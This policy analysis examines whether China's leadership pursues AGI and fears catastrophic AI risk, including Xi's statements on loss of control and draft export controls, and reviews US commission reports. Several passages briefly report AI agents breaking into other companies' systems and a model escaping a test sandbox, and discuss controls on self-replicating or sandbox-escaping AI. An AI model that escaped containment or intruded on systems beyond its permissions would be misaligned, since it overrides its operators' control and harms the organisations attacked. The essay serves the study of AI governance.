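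The second reason matters most for an agreement. A government that expects to catch up can tolerate a rival's lead and might accept rules that leave it in place, while one that expects the winner to take everything has to fear finishing even a month behind.

In April, after the Five-Year Plan appeared, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers did not aim to achieve AGI and that China was running several other races: to make models cheaper to run, to get people to use them and to put AI into physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same argument, and attributes the choice both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. *Full Stack*, a June 2025 RAND Corporation report by Chan, Smith and colleagues, had also found that policymakers were not focused on winning a race to AGI. Chan was the report's lead author, so the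 report, his testimony and his newsletter largely represent a single opinion.

Chan also proposed three actions that would reveal a secret sprint, which makes his argument easier to check than most.

- *Chip imports.* A government that expected AGI soon would buy as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could. When Washington allowed their sale to approved Chinese customers, Beijing hesitated, because it also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS, expects a mixture, with foreign chips for the more advanced tasks and a growing market share for Huawei.
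- *Control of computing power.* Beijing has not taken over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent. Its national computing network is a long-term attempt to make better use of machines scattered around the country. But the Five-Year Plan also includes a proposal to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters, as Triolo noticed.
- *Open models.* A government racing for an advantage would keep its best models secret, whereas Beijing encourages companies to publish theirs. This may be changing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the main Chinese AI conference, refers to public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. The heads of the laboratories said that no one in government had pressed them to close their models.

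Chan's tests are good evidence that Beijing does not expect AGI within a few years, but weaker evidence that it does not want AGI, because a government that expected AGI in the 2040s and wanted to build it on Chinese chips might also turn down some American chips today.

### What the government does

The government's most prominent AI programme, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI. Officials announced it in the 2024 work report, and the Central Committee included it in its recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan, according to Xinhua (2025). The State Council's August 2025 guidelines aim for 70 percent adoption of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Arcesati regards these figures as signals of where officials and companies should focus, since nobody could measure them exactly. According to AI News' *China’s Five-Year Plan details the targets for AI deployment*,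 planners want AI, for example, to improve industrial design, manage energy systems, help hospitals with diagnosis and adapt teaching to the pupil.

Provincial officials can win credit for getting factories to use AI, but they have no numerical target for AGI. This shows that the leaders' attention is on AI adoption, although, as Johnson argues, it does not prove that they have rejected AGI.

The programme also shows that China's leaders expect enormous change. In the August guidelines the State Council predicted a "revolutionary leap in productive forces", which for a Marxist party is a claim about the course of history. In a speech on 20 January 2026 Xi called AI epoch-making. Arcesati thinks the Party leadership sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, so Chan's comparison with the internet may understate the leaders' hopes. Xi's speech is good evidence that he expects AI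 to be transformative, but it is little evidence of whether he expects machines to equal people, because a technology can be epoch-making without being able to think, as electricity was.

State spending is consistent with this. After the 2017 plan, the government spent about $300 million on a national AI "megaproject", which ChinaTalk's sceptic describes as dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised one trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for the whole AI industry, including chips, robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. A new national venture capital fund of $138 billion has embodied AI as one of its main targets. These totals do not separate out the training of the most advanced models, so they do not show how much Beijing spends on it.

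The Chinese state has most clearly concentrated its efforts on semiconductors. A national fund raised $47 billion for the industry in its third round, and Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies. Chan, who sees no crash programme for AGI, told Congress that China had a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for chips.

China's lack of a state project for AGI is only limited evidence that its leaders are not pursuing it, because the US government has no such project either. American companies pay for the largest training runs themselves. The lack of a project is stronger evidence in China, where private money is much scarcer. By early 2025, Alibaba had invested about $1 billion in the start-up Moonshot, while Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. If Chinese leaders thought AGI was close and decisive, they would have a strong reason to fill the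 gap with public money. State funds did invest in the start-up Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in March 2025, but the amounts were similar to what it had raised before.

### What the companies want

The leaders of several Chinese AI companies say plainly that they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". He used the English abbreviation, so the term was not a translator's choice. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called pursuing AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, said the company existed to explore what AGI is.

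Alibaba matters more because it has more money. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in autumn 2025 that the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty, and that AI would go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. Earlier that year the company had committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to computing infrastructure, more than it had invested in the previous decade. This is still small by American standards. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan.

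Company statements are less reliable evidence because the speakers have commercial interests. Zhang spoke shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, and Wu's company sells the computing power that an AGI boom would require. Other executives disagree with them. Robin Li of Baidu has said the most powerful AI is far from AGI and nobody knows how to reach it. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei thinks China should use AI for practical problems and leave the philosophical questions to the Americans.

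Johnson quotes Wu as a sign of what the Party-state now believes, but Wu runs a company and does not speak for the Party. The leaders do know what these men say. Xi met Liang in February 2025, and Premier Li Qiang has met Liang and the founder of MiniMax, another start-up with AGI ambitions. ChinaTalk's sceptic observed, however, that hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at Xi's meeting. The government work report that followed Liang's discussion with Li mentioned AI Plus and AI-enabled phones but showed no sign of a push for AGI.

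Companies may also get close to AGI without calling it that. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that trained on records of its own work. The institute claimed that the system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, about the share that Anthropic reported for May. Neither described its work as AI that improves itself, and the Shanghai researchers presented theirs as a contribution to AI Plus. Qian concludes that analysts who search Chinese documents for American vocabulary will miss such projects.

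The two governments would therefore have to account for Chinese companies whose ambitions Xi may not share when negotiating limits on advanced AI. Chinese leaders might sincerely promise not to race toward AGI while Alibaba and DeepSeek continued to pursue it.

### Chips or disbelief

Another possible explanation for Beijing's emphasis on applications is that Chinese leaders believe in AGI as firmly as AI developers in California do, but lack the chips to pursue it. If so, their apparent indifference to AGI might last only as long as export controls keep chips scarce, which would make it a risky basis for American negotiators to rely on in an agreement.

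Chan told Congress that American export controls and limited capital had forced Chinese companies to get more from fewer chips. Qian suspects that the chip shortage has influenced ideas as well as engineering. China is losing if AGI depends on enormous computing power, but if it depends on robots learning in factories, China has more factories and robots, and time to improve its chips. Chinese researchers and officials therefore have a reason to prefer the theory in which their country does well, and may sincerely come to believe it.

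However, a chip shortage is unlikely to be the main cause of the preference for practical uses of AI, because the preference came first. Xi was listing uses for AI in industry, medicine and policing in October 2018, four years before the United States imposed its broad controls on advanced chips. The controls may still have strengthened the preference.

China has also spread its AI chips thinly, though a government that believes in AGI ought to concentrate scarce resources. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across many small sites where some stood idle. In the 1960s, when China was far poorer, it built nuclear weapons and a satellite by putting scarce scientists and materials into a few projects. Xi has praised that kind of mobilisation in general terms, but ChinaTalk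 found no sign by early 2025 that he had applied it to AGI.

The scattered chips may reflect bad administration more than disbelief in AGI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, explains that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. The new plan gives central planners more control over where data centres go, which would help the government whether it wanted to train larger models or only to stop wasting money.

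The shortage of computing power seems to explain the companies' behavior better than the leaders'. DeepSeek and Moonshot want AGI and economise on computing because they must. Beijing was interested in applications before the shortage, and it hesitated when Washington offered to relieve it. Most likely, China's top leaders expect AI to transform the economy, do not expect AGI soon, and are willing to pay for some research in case they are wrong.

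Future decisions could show whether that is right:

| Decision | If chips are the obstacle | If leaders do not expect AGI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets additional chips | A few companies, for very large training runs | Many users, mostly to run existing models |
| Foreign chips | Buy as many as Washington allows | Limit purchases to protect Huawei and others |
| Scattered data centres | Combine them into a few huge clusters | Link them to reduce waste |
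| The strongest Chinese models | Restrict their release | Keep encouraging companies to publish them |
| Annual government targets | Include training capacity or AGI research | Stay with adoption |

No single piece of evidence would settle the question. Beijing might restrict its best models, for example, to gain something in trade talks or because it feared that criminals would use them. The best test is how leaders allocate additional chips, because it shows what they choose to do when chips are less scarce. The supply is already growing. Chinese companies made 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Chan told Congress that Chinese manufacturers hoped to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

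## How seriously China's leaders treat catastrophic risk

China's leaders could fear a catastrophe from AI without expecting AGI soon. A model could help criminals shut down a power grid even if it were worse than people at everything else.

Chinese officials at almost every level have warned about AI since 2023, but they use the same few words for different things. Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security", and officials apply it to political material that might weaken the Party's hold on power as well as to misuse, accidents and loss of control. An agreement with Washington could reduce misuse, accidents and loss of control, but China's censors can deal with political material on their own. A leader who worries mainly about political material therefore has little reason to want an agreement.

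### The wording from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the Party body that directs domestic and foreign security. The readout's only phrase on AI calls for raising the standard of "security governance" for network data and AI. Xi also told officials to prepare for worst-case scenarios in national security as a whole, which some foreign newspapers reported as a warning about AI. Pairing AI with network data suggests that the commission had information risks in mind, such as secrets leaking out of China or hostile material reaching Chinese readers. The meeting shows that Xi considered AI a security matter six months after ChatGPT's release, but it doesn't show that he feared mass harm from it.

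Five months later Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative to foreign leaders at a forum in Beijing. It covered more dangers, and called on governments to test AI according to its level of risk and on developers to make their systems more predictable. It also called for keeping AI away from terrorists and organised criminals, opposed using AI to manipulate opinion in other countries, and said that AI should remain under human control at all times. The initiative is not binding, but it already contained Xi's best-known phrase from 2026, about human control, almost three years before he used it in Shanghai.

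The Central Committee's Third Plenum decision of July 2024 carries much more weight inside China. In a passage on managing the internet and public opinion, the Central Committee promised better ways to develop and manage generative AI. In a separate passage on public safety, which also covers food, medicines and biological hazards, it promised a system for supervising AI safety. The Committee therefore seems to have regarded AI safety as something different from censorship. But it did not name a danger, and the words just before the AI safety promise are about cybersecurity, so it may have had hacking in mind more than machines that escape control.

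In February 2025, the Central Committee and the State Council revised the national emergency plan and listed AI security alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Officials use the plan to prepare for events that hurt people or stop essential services, so political mistakes by chatbots were probably not the reason for adding AI. But the plan covers every kind of emergency, and the drafters mentioned AI only briefly and did not describe what an AI emergency would look like.

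Chinese officials described runaway AI in detail only in a text of much lower rank. In September 2024, a national standards committee that works with the cyberspace regulator published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its experts warned that AI could make it easier to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports a third version in September 2026 that extends to AI agents and open-source models, but this still needs to be checked against the regulator's own text.

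In documents for domestic readers, higher-ranking drafters described the danger more vaguely. Technical experts wrote about machines that copy themselves, while the Central Committee wrote about "AI safety". This could mean that the experts' fears had not reached the top, or only that high-ranking bodies always write in general terms.

### What Xi said in 2026

Xi became more specific in 2026. In a speech to the Politburo on 30 January, he named technology getting out of control (技术失控) as a risk, alongside ethical lapses and the misuse of data. He was not talking about AI alone. The industries he listed were quantum technology, biological manufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G mobile networks, so the warning could apply to engineered microbes as well as robots.

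Outsiders did not learn of this remark for four months. In Xinhua's readout, Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks", according to a translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (*At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026). The phrase about loss of control became public when the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech at the start of June, as CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, had announced the day before. Party editors could have sharpened the wording in the meantime, but they presented it as what Xi said in January.

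Much the same happened with his speech of 8 July, to about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full Xinhua text. In the last of its six points, on ethics and security, Xi said that AI and other frontier technologies were spreading faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑) was increasingly apparent. The summary on the same newspaper page omits this, as does Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), which mentions AI as a field for major projects but not as a source of danger.

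Twice in six months, the official summary was milder than the speech. Xinhua's staff may have thought the warnings unimportant or preferred a cheerful tone for the public. Analysts who count warnings in readouts will probably underestimate how many Xi gives. He may also have said more about danger at the April 2025 session on AI than its readout shows.

It is harder to judge how alarmed Xi was in July. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) seems to overstate the change in his tone, which it describes as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The double-edged sword he spoke of is a stock image for something with good and bad uses, and both can become more apparent at once. He also applied it to "AI and other frontier technologies", in a speech mostly about research funding, talent and self-reliance. In the complete translation, Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's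 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, his instructions are to clarify ethical standards for AI and the life sciences, improve monitoring and emergency response, and better protect key sites and facilities. The last suggests that his worries included sabotage and cyberattacks.

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had opened it in 2025 and said that balancing development and security urgently required further consensus, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Xi was firmer. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), security is the second of his four points. He repeated his earlier request for monitoring, warning and emergency systems, this time to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". In the same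 paragraph he complained that some countries stretch national security too far.

Near the end, in the English version, Xi promises to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". His Chinese wording is more pointed: the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (防范失控). He did not say what the measures were.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, in a DigiChina collection of comments on the speech, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She thinks he probably meant AI systems misbehaving, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intended. She sees a possible hint that they do in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

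The hint is weaker than it looks, because those two words closely match the categories in the 2025 safety framework and Xi's speechwriters may have taken them from there. If they did, the technical experts' vocabulary had still reached Xi's office within a year. Arcesati also points to an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay treated preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI as part of human control. A leader who understands control this way might worry more about citizens who let machines think for them than about a machine that resists being switched off.

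### What Chinese regulators require

China's government can require companies to test chatbots before release, a power that American agencies lack. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register the model with the cyberspace regulator, which can refuse. This process takes companies time and money.

China's tests for AI models are mostly about content. The technical requirements that the standards committee published in 2024 list 31 kinds of risk, grouped as violating socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringing others' rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions to check what its model writes. None of the 31 risks is about whether the model could help someone build a weapon, copy itself or evade its operators. The system is good evidence that the leadership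 worries about political content. It could later serve other purposes, since the officials, the paperwork and the power to refuse approval already exist.

Regulators enforced similar priorities in 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. Mills reports penalties for the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI over labelling. In July, four days before Xi spoke about loss of control, officials began work on a benchmark, or standard set of safety tests, for large models. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) gives the concerns behind it as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

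Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in the DigiChina collection that China still focuses on the safety of applications and imposes "modest requirements" on the underlying models. When Chinese models lagged behind American ones, she says, decision makers treated the safety of those models as a distant problem.

China's safety institutions give a similar impression. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It began as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the industry ministry's research academy, CAICT, rather than as an agency with its own staff and laboratories. The head of CAICT, Yu Xiaohui, lectured the Politburo at the January 2026 session, so at least one of the coalition's members has access to China's top leaders.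 But the lecture did not commit the government to act, and the coalition has no legal power to delay a product.

#### The draft export ban

The best candidate for a costly signal came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, counts 23 that involve AI. The proposed rules would be binding, and would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes (the sealed environments in which engineers test software) or replicating itself. Safety researchers look for escape and replication because a system would need those abilities to get away from its operators.

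Companies would also need a licence to export the strongest general models. Colville lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- at least two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts during training;
- training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed;
- a place in the top ten of a Chinese or international ranking.

A commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters that China's planned controls on AI exports would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The spokesperson described the risk as an attack by non-state groups or other malicious actors on infrastructure, defence industries or government systems. In April, Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in London had warned that groups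 with little technical skill might gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

The draft has two weaknesses as evidence that Beijing fears a catastrophe. First, it controls only exports, so a Chinese laboratory could still build a model that replicates itself and run it in China. A government whose main fear was losing control of AI would start with the laboratory, because export licensing would not stop a system from escaping. Second, officials could want licences for advanced models as something to bargain with. The list also covers solar panels and gene therapies, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as a toolbox of dependencies that Beijing can use against other countries. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, when the first Trump administration was threatening to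 ban TikTok. Bargaining explains the outright ban on hacking tools less well, since a government cannot trade access to something it refuses to export.

The ministries gave the public a month to comment, but immediately required exporters of any listed technology to register each transfer beforehand, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Open-source models would get easier treatment, such as automatic licences.

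Chinese companies have already changed some products. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg) describes recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot with weaker hacking abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba released its latest flagship without its weights, the files that would let outsiders run and modify it. Most of this followed the October draft, so the companies may have acted more from obedience than worry. But before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI checked the model for security problems and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

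These costs are real, and the companies bore them because of hacking. Neither the draft nor the existing tests limit the size of model a Chinese company may train, and Beijing has not publicly halted or delayed any AI project for fear of a catastrophe. On 8 July Xi asked for more major AI projects.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

Xi's speeches in July were probably not a reaction to the summer's most alarming AI incident, in which OpenAI's own agents likely broke into Hugging Face. Xi spoke in Shanghai on 17 July, and OpenAI did not establish its agents' likely role until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

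The clearest official response came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told a press conference that the government was speeding up AI legislation. He said it would set safety standards for the whole life of a system, from its data and computing power to its use, and that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised transition periods to make compliance cheaper, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under looser rules.

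ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), from a Chinese news site, presents this as China's answer to the Hugging Face breach and to three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models. That link is the site's own, and Wang's quoted remarks do not mention either company. The planners had also prepared some of this before the summer. The Five-Year Plan of March already included regulatory sandboxes and "trigger-based" supervision, in which officials step in once a particular event or threshold occurs. The incidents may have made officials hurry, but they did not start the policy.

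ifeng names only American failures. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, as Ding and Anderson report, though it did not go on to attack other companies. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. How Beijing deals with a Chinese model that escapes will be better evidence of its concern than anything its officials say about American ones. A duty to disclose incidents would help, if it is binding and covers tests inside laboratories.

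### Rising concern or standing abroad

Xi may be more worried about AI than he used to be. In April 2025 he referred to unnamed "risks and challenges", in January 2026 to technology in general getting out of control, and in July to loss of control over AI. Lu sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift", noting that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks, if at all, while Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai. She suggests the shift came now because Chinese models are close enough to the best that Beijing has to deal with their dangers. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the same collection, expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

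If Xi were very worried, however, the rules would look different. After three years of warnings, the compulsory tests still deal mainly with content, and the new benchmark deals mainly with leaks and hallucinations. Xi also still encouraged open-source AI in the speech where he warned about loss of control, although a developer cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded it. The delay may be only bureaucratic, since a speech in July could hardly produce a law by December, but the Central Committee promised supervision more than two years ago.

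Another explanation is that Chinese leaders talk about control to gain influence abroad. Xi spoke in Shanghai to foreign officials, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places and help with weather warnings. He also celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is based in the city. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, reads his appearance as a sign that AI had become a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. Xi's warning to scientists on 8 July gives this explanation some support, because in its last paragraph he told them to publicise Chinese proposals on governing technology and to increase China's influence over international rules. Lu, too, thinks a country that wants to lead must engage with fears that others share.

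Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo in January, when no foreigners were present, and Xinhua left it out of the readout. The hope of influence abroad does not explain that, or the emergency plan, which is for Chinese officials. Party bodies at home also studied the Shanghai speech, and the Party committee of Jishou University, in Hunan province, made it the first item at a meeting on 29 July. The export draft harms China's standing abroad, because Beijing had been courting poorer countries with open models and now proposes to require licences to export the best ones.

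Xi has probably become more concerned about AI, and he probably also finds it useful to say so. The evidence of concern is strongest for misuse, especially hacking, where officials have named the danger and drafted a ban, and companies have weakened their products. It is weaker for accidents, which the emergency plan seems to cover but does not describe. For loss of control, the evidence is mostly statements. Xi has now said publicly that humans could lose control of AI, which he had no need to do, but he has not said how likely this is or whether it could kill large numbers of people. No Chinese rule yet requires developers to test for it before using a model in China.

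The promised AI law could change that. If Xi takes loss of control seriously, the law will probably require laboratories to test whether their strongest models can deceive people, copy themselves or escape, and give an agency the power to stop projects that fail. If it adds only labels, content checks and voluntary standards, his warning in Shanghai will look much more like diplomacy.

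## What US commission reports say about AGI and China

People who think Washington is racing China to AGI often cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which in November 2024 proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. An earlier commission, which studied AI for longer, said little about AGI and recommended talks with Beijing.

### How a commission works

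Congress creates a commission when it wants more detailed advice on a subject than its own committees have time to prepare. The founding law sets the commission's questions and specifies who will choose its members. Congress created the USCC in October 2000, when it was opening up trade with China. Mike Kuiken, now the commission's vice chair, says in the interview *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved the trade measures but wanted someone to keep watch on both China and the executive branch. Each party's leaders in the House and Senate appoint six of the 12 members.

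USCC commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. For the commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), they heard 50 witnesses from government, business, universities and think tanks. They also receive classified briefings, and then agree on a report and recommendations. Between reports, they talk to officials, including the head of export controls at the Commerce Department.

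A member of Congress can put a recommendation in a bill, most easily in the defence act, which Congress passes every year. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the USCC as generally hardline on China and its recommendations as "often not acted upon".

### The 2021 commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In their final report in March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. They called for the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025 and for federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by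 2026.

They wrote mostly about AI that already existed or soon would, such as software that finds targets, detects cyberattacks or sorts intelligence. They listed "more general" AI among research priorities for defence. They didn't present AGI as a prize that one country would win, and they didn't propose a crash programme to build it.

They also advised the president to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. They proposed discussing with China how AI might make a military crisis harder to control, for example if automated systems reacted to each other faster than commanders could. A separate high-level dialogue on science and technology would address shared problems such as climate change and let each side raise complaints.

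The commissioners thought a narrow promise about nuclear weapons was worth seeking, but they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that China and Russia would comply and saw no good way to check. Three years later the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Congress wrote several of the commission's proposals into its annual defence acts. The commission's members had an advantage over the USCC's because Congress had asked them only about AI.

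### The Manhattan Project recommendation of 2024

The first of the 32 recommendations the USCC published on 19 November 2024 was about AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They added that it would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, because a system that only matched a competent lawyer or engineer would not meet it. A system that beat the best human minds at everything would be close to what most people call superintelligence.

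The commissioners wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to fund those contracts. They also wanted the Pentagon to give orders for the AI industry its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. They did not ask for a secret government laboratory like the one at Los Alamos. The recommendation did not include a cost for the programme, a test that a system would have to pass, or a plan for keeping control of one that could outthink its operators.

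The commission's evidence that China was racing to build AGI was thin. Its report covered AI in the same chapter as quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, and the commissioners had held one hearing on emerging technologies, in February 2024, but none on AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their conclusion that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. That could be true even if nobody in China were trying to build AGI. The best evidence of a Chinese race to AGI appeared later, and most specialists still doubt that China's top leaders are pursuing one.

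Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal on different grounds. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. By that reasoning, the United States should hurry whether or not China is racing, because the first country to build AGI would gain so much. But this assumes that whoever builds AGI can control it. If they can't, the first country to build it may gain no advantage and instead be where the disaster starts.

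The recommendation alarmed many people who work on AI. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the commission as well respected in Washington and says that every AI policy researcher's phone lit up at once. Ball later worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. Critics objected that the commissioners had not shown that China was racing, and argued that a race was the least safe way to develop the technology.

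Schmidt was among the opponents. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a visible American sprint would make both countries less safe, because China would try to stop the United States from building a weapon that could dominate it, perhaps by sabotaging the project or striking its data centres. But this objection depends on Chinese leaders believing that AGI is close and decisive. If they don't, they have little reason to take such risks, and an American programme might proceed without much interference until they changed their minds.

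### The 2025 report

A year later, AGI was no longer on the commission's public list of priorities. The commissioners adopted their 2025 report unanimously, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. None of the six hearings held for the report had AI in its title. The commissioners' top request was for a single agency to run export controls and sanctions.

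The full texts are in USCC's online list, *Recommendations*. One of the ten priority items is classified, and the public is told only that it concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so it could be about AGI. The other nine do not mention AGI, and their proposals on AI are mainly about chips. The commissioners wanted tracking technology in advanced chips exported from the United States, and they wanted Chinese customers to rent the most powerful permitted chips through the cloud instead of buying them. Cloud companies would have to identify those customers and report suspicious use.

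If Chinese companies rented chips instead of buying them, Washington could see more of what they did with the chips and could cut off their access. Governments that wanted to limit the training of dangerous systems would need something similar, but the commissioners were thinking of Chinese soldiers and spies. The Commerce Department later moved in nearly the opposite direction, issuing rules in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in other countries' data centres.

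The commissioners had shifted to describing a race in quantum computing. They proposed a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, and warned that the first country to build a quantum computer able to break today's codes could gain an irreversible advantage. Because they lacked evidence about China, they wrote that they presumed, for the purposes of the recommendation, that it was racing and probably hiding its most advanced work.

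That presumption is reasonable for a body whose job is to warn, because a missed threat could do far more harm than a false alarm. But it is not evidence of what Chinese leaders are doing. If commissioners apply the same rule to AGI, they will recommend a race whether or not China is racing.

### The 2026 report

The USCC published its latest report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, on 18 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chapter 8 is about "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". The stack is everything that an AI product depends on, from the silicon wafers that become chips to the weights of a finished model. The chapter is labelled "Part One", so the commissioners presumably intend to return to the subject.

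Much of what the commission claims is about hardware. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports its finding that Chinese companies such as Huawei still trail Nvidia and AMD, and that China is also behind in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and the software programmers use to run Nvidia's chips. The commissioners call the resulting gap in computing power "substantial" and attribute it largely to American export controls, which they accuse China of evading. They also found that the Chinese military wants Nvidia's chips for what it calls "intelligentised warfare", in which AI helps to run weapons and make decisions (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026).

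*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), an earlier paper by the commission's staff, argues that China has bet on open AI models. This fits badly with the idea of a race to AGI, in which Beijing would want the best models kept secret. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge little for them, so more people use them, and that use helps the laboratories improve the next version. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

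Radio Free Asia (2026), the US-funded broadcaster, summarised the report's 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, without mentioning AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The 705-page report may well discuss AGI in places that a short news summary left out, but another proposal on the scale of a Manhattan Project would surely have led the coverage.

The commissioners' main AI recommendation concerns Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They worry that these models could leak data or weaken cybersecurity, so they want independent evaluations and expiring permits before anyone uses one in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. They also want companies to certify that selling advanced AI chips to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need.

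The commissioners proposed independent evaluators only for Chinese models in certain uses, though Congress could use them to test any powerful model, including American ones. The proposal came four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The commissioners' reported recommendations address the risk of Americans using Chinese technology, not the risk of developers losing control of an AI.

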